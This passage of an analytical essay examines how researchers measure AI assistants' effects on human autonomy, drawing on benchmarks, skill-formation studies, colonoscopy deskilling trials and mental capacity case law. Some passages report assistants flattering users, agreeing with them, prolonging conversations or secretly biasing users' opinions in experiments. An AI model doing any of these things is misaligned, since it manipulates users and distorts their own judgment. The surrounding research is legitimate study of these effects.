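Sharma and colleagues write that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". It depends on whether a person's belief, judgment or action went wrong on a particular occasion, so a person can be disempowered without losing any ability. For the same reason, they exclude loss of skill unless it affects how well people perceive, judge or act. This makes theirs a decision-level measure.

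They illustrate the point with someone who values a forest that a development project would clear. She is short of time, so she asks an assistant to draft a public comment on the project. If the draft misstates her position and she submits it, her action does not fit her values. But she is still as able as ever to write a comment herself, so a test of her general abilities would not detect the problem.

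The definition fits the example well, but it differs from Faden and Beauchamp's standard. Suppose she submitted the draft without reading it. Then she resembles the patient who signs an unread form, and her choice fails by either standard. Suppose instead that she read the draft, noticed it was milder than she wanted, and submitted it anyway because the deadline was ten minutes away. She acted intentionally, knew what the comment said and could have held it back, so Faden and Beauchamp could call her choice autonomous even though the comment doesn't match her values. Or suppose she never read the draft but it happened to express her view perfectly. Her action then fits her values, so nothing went wrong on Sharma and colleagues' definition, even though she did not know what she was telling the authorities.

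The rating of potential cannot distinguish these cases. The transcript could contain the same request each time, and each draft would presumably get the same rating under the guidelines, since the assistant wrote something that involved her values with little help from her. The rating describes the opportunity for distortion. Measuring the outcome would also require knowing what she thought and what she submitted.

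At the top of the scale, the ratings concern more than outcomes. The guidelines for severe action distortion potential refer to a reduced capacity to make decisions and to users who cannot manage basic activities without the assistant, which are facts about a person's life. A single public comment would hardly qualify, even if it badly misrepresented its sender. Few conversations cover enough of someone's life to show that they have stopped deciding for themselves, which may be why action distortion has the highest rate of moderate ratings and the lowest rate of severe ones.

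### HumanAgencyBench

Conversations with one company's assistant do not show how other assistants would have responded to the same users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models from several companies on six kinds of behavior that they think support human agency. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 varied messages for each behavior. Each model replied once to each of the 3,000 messages.

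| Behavior | The imaginary user | A reply that scores well | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asks for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than money | Works with that value | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | Corrects it without being asked | 39.6% |
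| Defer important decisions | Wants the assistant to make a major life decision | Leaves the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Wants help with a problem but not the answer | Gives hints and asks questions | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declines and explains the risks | 33.0% |

Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies by starting at ten points and deducting points for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asked why a measure of fit kept falling as she added variables, and wanted guidance without a direct explanation. One Claude model suggested a small experiment and asked her questions about it, and scored ten. An older Claude model explained the answer and scored zero. It lost seven points for giving the solution, five for leaving her nothing to work out, and more for asking no questions and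 suggesting no further steps.

To check this scoring, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. So o3 applied the criteria at least as consistently as the people did, but the low agreement among people suggests that it is often unclear whether a reply supports agency, even with written criteria.

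Scores also differed greatly between behaviors. Anthropic's models had the highest average overall but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. xAI's Grok models did well where supporting agency mostly meant following instructions. They did worst on important decisions and social boundaries, where the assistant had to resist what the user asked for. An overall ranking would hide these differences, and Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a leaderboard.

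In any case, these 2025 rankings are a poor guide to the assistants people use now, because results can change greatly from one version to the next. Even within the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for social boundaries and the later Claude 4 Sonnet only 12.7%. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested some related behaviors more recently, in 26 models, including several from September 2026. It used 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real chats and checked for nine faults, such as flattery, claiming to have feelings, and trying to prolong the conversation. Grok 3 had the worst result, with faults in 67.3% of checks, and Grok 4.7, nineteen months later, had the best, with 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 had faults in 28.6%. The two tests are too different for their scores to be compared directly.

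A deeper problem with HumanAgencyBench is that its scores don't match its definition of agency. Sturgeon and colleagues define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. This definition is about persons, but the benchmark scores single replies to imaginary users, so it can't measure whether a hint makes a student better at statistics or an answer makes them worse.

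Some of the six behaviors concern a single choice. Correcting a false claim improves understanding, and steering a user away from their own values might be a controlling influence. Encouraging learning and declining a relationship are supposed to matter over a longer period, as the user becomes more capable or avoids depending on the assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues recognize that this longer-term effect is a prediction about people and suggest testing it with randomized trials in education.

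An assistant can also look better in single replies than in a longer exchange. When Huang and colleagues tested 229 continuations of real chats, they found faults more often than in replies to opening messages. But the differences between models were similar in both tests, so single replies may still be useful for comparing assistants.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose Leila asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city. The assistant recommends it and writes her an acceptance letter, and she replies that the letter is perfect and she will send it. She may have decided a week ago, after talking with her sister, and wanted only the letter. She may have been undecided until she saw the draft. Or she may have changed her mind later and never sent it. The transcript would be the same in all three cases, so its rating would be the same too.

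A transcript gives almost no evidence for applying the counterfactual test, because it doesn't include what Leila would have decided alone. A randomized comparison could estimate this, at least for a group of people like her. A transcript also gives little evidence for applying the endorsement test, unless she returns to the conversation and says what she thinks of the advice. Luettgau and colleagues learned whether people had followed an assistant's advice only by asking them two or three weeks later.

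Transcripts are much more useful for the process test, because they record what the assistant told the user. They can also reveal things the user missed. In Yang's experiment, for example, anyone who compared the instruction with the altered letter could have seen that the letter suspended the investment instead of cancelling it.

But a rater can check the assistant's statements only against what the rater knows. If the assistant told Leila about the salary but not the cost of housing, a rater who knew nothing about rents in that city would see nothing wrong with the transcript. The same problem affects conversations about people who aren't present. When a woman describes her husband and Claude calls him abusive, the rater has only her account. He may be abusive, in which case Claude has helped her see her situation accurately, but calling him abusive could still raise the rating for value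 judgment distortion potential.

Ratings of single conversations are also a poor measure of an assistant's influence on a person. A rate of one severe conversation in 1,300 doesn't mean that one user in 1,300 had one, because a few people might account for many of them. If someone asks about a different small household decision in each of twenty conversations, all twenty could be rated mild, and nobody would notice that the assistant was making the household's decisions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they examined each conversation in isolation, and recommend following users across conversations and interviewing them.

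To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations in the main sample. Their examples come from summaries that an AI model wrote of groups of similar conversations. During development, they found that such summaries did not always match the transcripts.

### Delegation as an autonomous choice

Both rating systems give an assistant a worse rating for making decisions that users ask it to make. But asking may itself be an autonomous choice. Faden and Beauchamp allow a patient to authorize a doctor to make every decision about treatment. A father with a sick child who tells an assistant to book the cheapest suitable flight and write to his employer hasn't lost control of anything that matters to him. If the assistant insisted on discussing his priorities first, it would obstruct the decision he had already made to let someone else handle the details.

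HumanAgencyBench is especially open to this objection. In its tests on important decisions, the imaginary users say they want the assistant to decide and give reasons, such as stress. A reply loses points if it complies. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people should not rely on current assistants for such decisions after one brief exchange. That may be good advice about how far to trust an assistant, but it doesn't show that a person who trusts one has failed to choose.

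Sharma and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that deference is neither bad in itself nor a sign of disempowerment, since children properly defer to parents and adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority. They care whether it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values, and they think the danger is greater without informed consent or safeguards. Anthropic's summary likewise describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. But the ratings of potential make little allowance for this, since repeated requests for direction on personal decisions raise the rating for action distortion even if the user has a good reason for making them.

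People who delegate tasks to AI often keep some control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that participants judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should have the final say over consequential decisions. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyzed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks for its users, and emphasizes the conditions users set on what it may spend, what it may access, and when it must ask. If the father limits the fare to $300 and wants to approve the booking, he has delegated the search and kept the decision. Raters could record such conditions from a transcript, and the conditions would be better evidence about his autonomy than how often he asked for help.

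A request alone does not make delegation autonomous, because the three conditions apply to the request too. A man who asks whether his neighbors are spying on him may want an independent opinion. If he doesn't know that assistants tend to agree with their users, he misunderstands what he is relying on. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out a similar risk with values, which models acquire from training and from companies' decisions. Users who take a model's answers as neutral information may adopt those values without realizing it. The paper also stresses that delegation is not necessarily harmful and that its effects depend on the alternative. Relying on an assistant for medical advice might be a poor choice for someone who has a good doctor but a sensible one for someone who has no doctor.

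Someone who makes a well-informed decision to delegate a choice has still not made that choice, just as a patient who trusts the doctor and signs without reading has not authorized the particular operation. Often this doesn't matter. The father doesn't need to know why the assistant preferred one airline. But an apology, a declaration of love or a public comment is supposed to express what the sender thinks, and having an assistant write all of it can defeat that purpose. Some users who sent Claude's messages to their partners had asked for every word and still felt afterward that someone else had been speaking.

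## Measuring effects on the person over time

Someone who lets an assistant write one message to a partner may regret that message, but if they do it every week for two years, they may find it harder to write one alone. No single message would show this, so researchers have to test the person more than once.

Repeating a test of single choices is not enough, because a person's autonomy isn't the sum of the autonomy of their choices. Researchers also need to know whether the person can still decide and act without the assistant, whether they have plans of their own that last long enough to pursue, and whether their circumstances leave them room to carry those plans out. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, divide autonomy in a similar way. They count both the capacity for self-government and its exercise as parts of autonomy, so someone who has the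 capacity but never uses it lacks part of autonomy. They also list money, legal rights and information among the preconditions of autonomy.

Suppose Leila consults an assistant on every big decision for two years. Researchers could take the assistant away for a week and watch her compare two job offers. They could ask her every few months what her goals are and check what she has done to pursue them. They could also find out whether she could afford to change jobs if she wanted to. A good result on one measure would not make up for a bad result on another. She might compare offers expertly but change her goals every month, like Pugh's gourmand. Since people change over two years anyway, the researchers would also need to compare her with similar people who had no assistant.

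### Questionnaires about autonomy in general

Psychologists usually measure people's autonomy by asking them to describe themselves. In the Index of Autonomous Functioning, which Netta Weinstein, Andrew Przybylski and Richard Ryan published in 2012, people rate how true each of fifteen statements is of them. Five statements concern whether their actions express their values, five whether they give in to pressure from others or from themselves, and five whether they take an interest in why they feel and act as they do.

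The index might detect Martin's guilt about disappointing his parents, since one of the statements is about doing things to avoid feeling bad about oneself. But Oshana's "angel of the house" would probably score well, because she values her way of life and feels no pressure. None of the statements cover her education, her money, or who makes the family's decisions.

The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, from 2015, is based on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships to flourish. Eight of the scale's 24 statements concern autonomy. Four describe a sense of choice and of doing what one really wants, and four describe feeling forced or obliged. Bari would score low on autonomy if she resented her family's control over her life, and high if she had come to prefer it.

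Both questionnaires measure how autonomous people feel. Laitinen and Sahlgren say this feeling can be mistaken and distinguish it from autonomy itself, though they also think full autonomy requires self-respect, which includes seeing oneself as autonomous. A fall in Leila's scores would therefore be a reason to worry, but steady scores would not show that she could manage without the assistant. Even the statements about competence measure how capable people feel, and an assistant could make her feel more capable while her own abilities declined.

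### Programmers learning with an assistant

Researchers have to test people without AI to find out what they can do alone. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a fourteen-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding mistakes in it.

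Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. The score gap was largest on questions about finding mistakes. The median programmer without the assistant ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the median programmer who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors themselves.

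How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants had it write all the code and pasted in the result. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the code, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. But the results suggest that the share of the work an assistant does is a poor measure of dependence, since the two who scored best also let it write their code.

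The experiment tested what programmers could do without the assistant, but only for one narrow skill and only straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin point out that people build skills over months or years, and nobody checked what these programmers remembered a week later. No one lost an ability they already had. The researchers had told them to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, so a programmer who had no further use for Trio might have been right to delegate. The quiz measured learning, which can matter to autonomy, but not autonomy itself.

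Tests like this are also hard to run. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only brought this down to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check recordings of people's screens. This problem would be much larger in a study lasting a year.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for signs in users' practice records that AI was replacing practice. Stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those whose records showed a larger increase in these signs tended to perform better without AI. The researchers suggest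 that contests that prohibit AI select people who use it to supplement their practice. This is plausible, but the records can't show what anyone would have learned without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure whether people gain abilities, but only in small groups, while companies' records cover enormous numbers of people but show them using abilities, not gaining or losing them. Sharma and colleagues' 1.5 million conversations share the limitation of company records, because a transcript ends before the user has to do anything alone.

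### Endoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the loss of an existing skill, rather than a failure to gain one, among 19 doctors at four Polish centers. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date.

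The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which suggests that any growths the doctors missed were mostly less dangerous.

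AI may not have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way, and gave changes in season and patient mix as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may just have been busier.

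A newer Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters.

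| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the trial doesn't rule out a fall of roughly five percentage points, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. It also measured a slightly different outcome. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

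Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. When the researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less carefully when there were none. This difference is important for autonomy because a person can drop a habit much faster than they can relearn a skill.

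Both studies measured one of the abilities that a doctor's autonomy at work depends on, since she has to find growths to practice medicine by her own judgment. They did not measure autonomy itself, and missing a growth does not mean that a doctor governs her own life any less.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything people chose. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

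These variations had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers had not assigned them to use it more. Someone who falls out with a close friend in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The falling-out would then have caused both changes, and the chatbot might even have helped.

Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial could compare ways of using one but could not measure the effect of using one at all. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) could measure that effect because some of its 183 participants talked to a companion chatbot for 21 days while others played word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health.

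Emotional dependence is the outcome closest to autonomy, because someone who can't face a day without a chatbot is less free to stop using it. But the two are different, since people also depend emotionally on their spouses and friends, and many philosophers would deny that this makes them less autonomous. Neither trial tested whether people could still make decisions alone, or whether they had plans and were carrying them out. A few weeks is also a short time for any of that to change.

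### Domain-specific autonomy

The abilities in the studies of programmers and endoscopists affect many choices, but only within one area of a person's life. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) call autonomy at this level domain-specific autonomy and define it as "the capacity for self-governed action within defined realms of skill or expertise". A radiologist might lose some of it in reading scans but remain fully autonomous in her finances and her marriage.

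One of the two parts of a person's autonomy in a domain is competence, the ability to make informed judgments in that domain. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI can damage competence immediately as well as over time. A radiologist learns to recognize when a patient has moved during a scan and spoiled the image, but an AI system's wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, so its users don't know when to stop relying on it and think for themselves.

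The other part is authenticity, which requires that the values people act on in the domain are their own. In an experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of an assistant that secretly favored one side. Afterwards, their opinions leaned toward the assistant's. Only 10% noticed the bias when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, people classified medical images with a biased AI system and kept making its mistakes after the researchers removed it. Both experiments tested people soon afterwards, so they do not show that such changes last.

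Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. This condition seems too easy to satisfy, since the writers who missed the assistant's bias could have become aware of its influence if someone had told them. An endorsement test would be more informative.

The definition also largely leaves out people's freedom to act. Ali, whose employer ignores her requests for different projects, may be highly competent and have values of her own, but she doesn't govern her working life. Buijsman and colleagues recognize this problem in their example of NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids are addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk losing their licenses, so a doctor might keep all her skill and still be unable to use it.

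They suggest several safeguards. One is to warn users when a system is likely to be wrong, for instance because a case is unlike those it learned from. NarxCare can count painkillers bought for a pet, so it could help to tell the doctor which prescriptions came from a vet. Another is to give people a task of their own instead of having them check the system's work. In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately, and the patient was sent for more tests if either flagged the scan. This detected more cancers and saved time, and the radiologist still had to read every scan.

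For tasks that people and AI have to share, such as programming, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, like the training pilots do. To protect people's values, they recommend small interruptions that prompt users to reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values. They admit that there is little evidence yet on whether the warnings, the practice or the interruptions work. There is also a danger that a system that adapts to its user may end up confirming whatever the user already thinks.

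### How good results can hide a loss

Suppose Omar makes 100 decisions at work with an assistant's advice. The assistant is wrong about 5 of them. Omar corrects 4 of these errors and never rejects good advice, so 99 of his decisions are sound. A year later, the assistant is still wrong 5 times in 100, but Omar now corrects only 2 of the errors, so 97 of his decisions are sound.

An employer who looked only at the results would see a fall of two points and might put it down to chance. But Omar's rate of catching errors has halved, from 80% to 40%. In general, if the assistant makes *e* errors in 100 decisions and the user catches a share *d* of them,

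sound decisions = 100 − *e*(1 − *d*).

The fewer errors an assistant makes, the less the results depend on *d*. The table shows the effect Omar's decline would have with assistants of different quality.

| Assistant's errors in 100 decisions | Sound decisions at first | Sound decisions a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| 5 | 99 | 97 |
| 20 | 96 | 88 |

With an excellent assistant, the decline would be almost invisible. It would show only if the assistant got worse or Omar had to use it for something it did badly, and by then he would be less able to notice. Researchers could measure the decline earlier by planting errors in the advice. If they planted 50 each time, Omar would catch about 40 at the start and about 20 a year later, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

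Researchers would still need to find out why he catches fewer errors. He may no longer be able to recognize a bad answer, or he may have stopped looking because the assistant is nearly always right. They could pay him for each error he finds. If he went back to catching 80%, he would have kept the ability and changed only his habits, as the Polish endoscopists may have done. Deciding to check less could even be a sensible choice of his own, provided he knew what he was giving up.

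van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with AI and without it separately. This would help, but Omar's case calls for a further test. Someone can do well alone and still accept bad advice when it is on the screen, so a hospital would also need to know how often its doctors overrule the system when it is wrong.

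### Losing a skill without losing autonomy

One could reply that people lose skills all the time and are often better off. After ten years with GPS, a sailor who used to find her position by the stars can no longer do it. But she can now sail under cloud and visit harbors she would once have avoided, so she has more control over where she goes. Buijsman and colleagues accept this kind of argument, saying that calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic but that this is rarely a problem. Similarly, a programmer who can produce more with an assistant than she ever could alone may have no reason to regret forgetting some of what she knew.

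van de Sande and colleagues defend the endoscopists in much the same way. If a reliable tool searches for growths, doctors can pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about the growths they find. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a published response, Budzyń and two of his co-authors don't dispute this, and describe their own study as a source of hypotheses, not conclusions.

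The reply is right that losing a skill is not in itself a loss of autonomy. Almost everyone would look helpless if a test took away all their tools and counted what they could no longer do. Omar's case also supports the reply. If he would get only 90 of the 100 decisions right on his own, he is better off with the assistant, even after his skill has declined.

But the sailor's case differs from many uses of an assistant because she will usually notice if GPS fails. The screen goes blank or shows her boat on a hill. Buijsman and colleagues make the same point about calculators, which are far more reliable than AI systems and whose serious mistakes are easier to spot. Omar can't see most of the assistant's errors, so for those decisions he doesn't know what he is choosing.

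The sailor can also prepare for a failure by carrying a second receiver and a paper chart. On Oshana's account, autonomous people can depend on others as long as nobody can withdraw the support arbitrarily. A company can change or discontinue an assistant without asking its users, so someone who can't make decisions without the assistant has given the company some power over their life, even if the company never uses that power.

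Above all, a sailor who uses GPS still decides where to go. Someone who asks an assistant which career to choose, or whether to end a relationship, may lose practice at working out what they want. For Meyers, autonomy consists largely in using the skills this takes. Reaching more harbors makes up for forgetting how to navigate by the stars, but better outcomes can't make up for a decline in these skills, because the person becomes less able to judge which outcomes would be better. Buijsman and colleagues also think losing autonomy over decisions and values is much worse than losing it over coding or mental arithmetic.

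An assistant need not have this effect. One that asked Leila what she wanted from a job and left her to compare the offers might make her better at such decisions. Similarly, the programmers who asked for explanations seem to have learned more than those who only asked for code. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people one kind of assistant or the other for a year, then asking them to work through an important decision alone.

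## Where impaired capacities break the distinction

The programmers and endoscopists started with good abilities, and researchers wanted to know whether they kept them. People with dementia, brain injuries or serious mental illness may already have lost much of theirs. Distinguishing autonomous choices from autonomous persons helps them because it lets someone who can't run their whole life keep making the decisions they are still able to make. But for some of these people, nobody can judge whether a choice is autonomous without also judging the person who makes it.

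### One decision at one time

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 determines when others may decide for an adult. Adults lack capacity under the Act if they cannot make a decision for themselves when it arises, because of some impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Section 3, *Inability to make decisions*, lists four things a person must be able to do:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision;
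2. retain that information;
3. use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
4. communicate the decision.

Someone who can't do one of these things lacks capacity for that decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. The list resembles the abilities in the MacArthur interview, though it includes memory and has no separate item for appreciation.

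Assessors must presume that an adult has capacity until the evidence makes it more likely than not that they lack it. Before reaching that conclusion, assessors must take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. A person who can remember the relevant information for only a short time can still have capacity. According to the UK government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a draft code of practice for people who apply the Act, "a person who lacks capacity" always means someone who lacks it for a particular decision at a particular time.

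A doctor who follows these rules can't conclude from a diagnosis of epilepsy that a patient is unable to decide about treatment. Under the same rules, a person can be able to make one decision and unable to make another. *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors* (Henke, 2025) describes a young woman, AW, with autism and post-traumatic stress disorder. In July 2024 the Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Act, authorized carers to confine her to her accommodation because there was evidence that she couldn't decide about her care. Six days later, assessors found that she could sign her own tenancy agreement.

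The Act sets the same test whatever is at stake. The US presidential commission instead proposed requiring more ability for decisions that could do more harm or good, an approach known as the sliding scale of risk. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, give the example of choosing between two painkillers, one slightly stronger but with a risk of nausea. A patient needs only modest abilities for this choice, but much better ones to choose between a painful treatment that prolongs life and a shorter, more comfortable life. Fogal and Schwan report that professional guidelines often endorse the scale, and that risk clearly influences how clinicians judge capacity in practice.

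### When capacity comes and goes

CDM, whom the courts identify by her initials, is a woman in her sixties with a personality disorder and unstable diabetes. Between June 2015 and September 2017 she went into hospital eleven times, mostly because of her diabetes, from the bungalow where she had lived with her late husband and their animals. She then moved into residential care, but she wanted to go home. In October 2018 an ambulance crew judged that she had the capacity to refuse to go to hospital, and left without her. By the next day she had been vomiting for two days, could not sit up and barely responded to her carers.

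Strong emotions often prevented CDM from weighing information about her treatment. Sometimes she may have been able to weigh it, but two experts agreed that nobody could predict when. She might also seem calm when she wasn't.

In 2018 Mr Justice Cohen held that CDM had capacity when she made appropriate decisions about her diabetes and lacked it when she made manifestly inappropriate ones, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* reports. Judging each decision separately respects the rule that capacity concerns a particular time, but it comes close to breaking the rule that an unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity. A nurse who saw CDM refuse insulin would have to infer from the refusal that she lacked the capacity to refuse. 39 Essex Chambers' *RB Greenwich v CDM* objects that the ruling leaves professionals without a suitable way to tell which decisions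 she makes with capacity.

In *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM*, another judge, Newton (2019), decided that managing CDM's diabetes was a single "macro-decision", and that she lacked the capacity to make it. He relied on Alison Beck, a psychologist, who explained that whether CDM should eat a carrot depends on what she has already eaten and what she will eat next. Her diet also affects how much insulin she needs, and her test results affect whether she should go to hospital. So a person can't understand one of these small decisions without understanding how it relates to the others.

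Beck also asked whether someone who made the small decisions capably nine times out of ten would have the capacity to manage their diabetes. If CDM faced four important decisions a day and independently had a 90% chance of making each one capably, her chance of getting through a week's 28 decisions without a lapse would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5%, though not every lapse would harm her. Beck thought CDM's real success rate was much lower than 90%.

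The Official Solicitor, who represented CDM, argued that a macro-decision could deprive people of many decisions they are able to make, and proposed instead grouping the decisions into diet, blood testing, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment, and assessing each group separately. Newton accepted that CDM might sometimes have the capacity to make a small decision. But he held that, since she lacked the capacity for the macro-decision, the question of fluctuating capacity did not arise. He stressed that his reasoning applied to her and not to everyone with diabetes.

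Grouping the decisions seems the better rule. Food and insulin depend on each other, but a nurse could explain to CDM that she might die today unless she went to hospital, whatever she had eaten last week. On Beck's evidence, CDM would still have lacked capacity to decide about her diet and about life-saving treatment, since she understood neither how to eat consistently nor how close she sometimes was to death. The court could therefore have protected her from the worst dangers without treating what she ate and whether she went to hospital as one decision.

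Later in 2019, Sir Mark Hedley considered PWK, a young man who might well have capacity when relaxed but not when anxious. Many things made him anxious. A second post, *Fluctuating capacity*, quotes Hedley's distinction between isolated and repeated decisions. Someone who makes a will needs capacity only on that occasion, whereas someone who manages their own affairs may have to decide something urgent at any time. PWK's decisions about where to live, his care, his contacts, his money and his car were all repeated decisions. Hedley therefore took a "longitudinal view" and found that PWK lacked capacity for all of them. He added that the closer PWK was to having capacity when a decision was made, the more weight his wishes should carry.

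Landmark Chambers' *Fluctuating Capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas* questions whether this approach fits an Act whose test is the person's ability at the time of the decision. Some judges have instead treated a person as having capacity and ruled in advance on what carers may do when the person loses it, which lawyers call an anticipatory declaration. The table summarizes the cases Henke reviews and her own.

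| Person | How capacity varied | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| PWK (2019) | He lost it when anxious, and many things made him anxious | Treated him as lacking capacity throughout |
| DN (2019) | He lost it during "meltdowns" | Ruled in advance for the meltdowns |
| PG (2023) | She lost it when anxious, even at home | Treated her as lacking capacity throughout |
| P (2024) | She lost it when she dissociated, which carers would find hard to recognize | Left carers to judge each occasion |
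| KZ (2024) | He lost it when his emotions overwhelmed him, which was clear to his carers | Ruled in advance for those occasions |
| AW (2025) | The evidence didn't show clearly when she would lose it | Found that she had capacity, and left carers to judge any crisis |

These results depend largely on whether carers can recognize when the person has lost capacity. If they can, as with KZ, a court can leave his other decisions to him. Otherwise it risks either taking away decisions the person could make or leaving them with decisions they couldn't. PWK lost the right to make decisions that he could sometimes make. AW regained hers after about a year of court orders that included locked doors and two staff with her at almost all times, although she had recently taken an overdose and might lose capacity again in a crisis. Both rulings may be right, but to reach them the judges needed evidence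 of how each person had behaved over many months, not just of one decision.

### Good answers and no dinner

Executive functions are the mental skills people use to plan, start and carry out actions. Damage to the brain's frontal lobes can impair these skills but leave speech and reasoning intact. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox, because the person does well in an interview but badly at home.

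The Conversation's *Frontal lobe paradox* describes a woman who persuaded a series of professionals that she could safely live alone after a serious brain injury. But she couldn't make her own meals or remember to take the medication that kept her alive, and she died at home soon afterwards. The article explains that an assessment can supply the support a person needs to seem capable. An interviewer asks the questions, keeps to the subject and decides what comes next, whereas at home the woman had to do all this herself.

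An assessor who used the Act's list might easily pass her. She could presumably understand that she needed to eat and take her tablets, remember this throughout the interview, and give sensible reasons for living alone. The difficulty is that "use" in the phrase "use or weigh" could mean only mentioning the information in an argument, which she did, or acting on it when the time comes, which she didn't do.

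However, requiring people to act on their decisions would go too far. William, who agrees that he should do his knee exercises but never gets around to them, would lack capacity to decide about physiotherapy, and most people who have broken a diet would lack capacity to decide about dieting. The Act avoids part of this problem because it counts an inability only if it results from an impairment of the mind or brain. But someone with a brain injury may still miss a tablet out of laziness rather than because of the injury.

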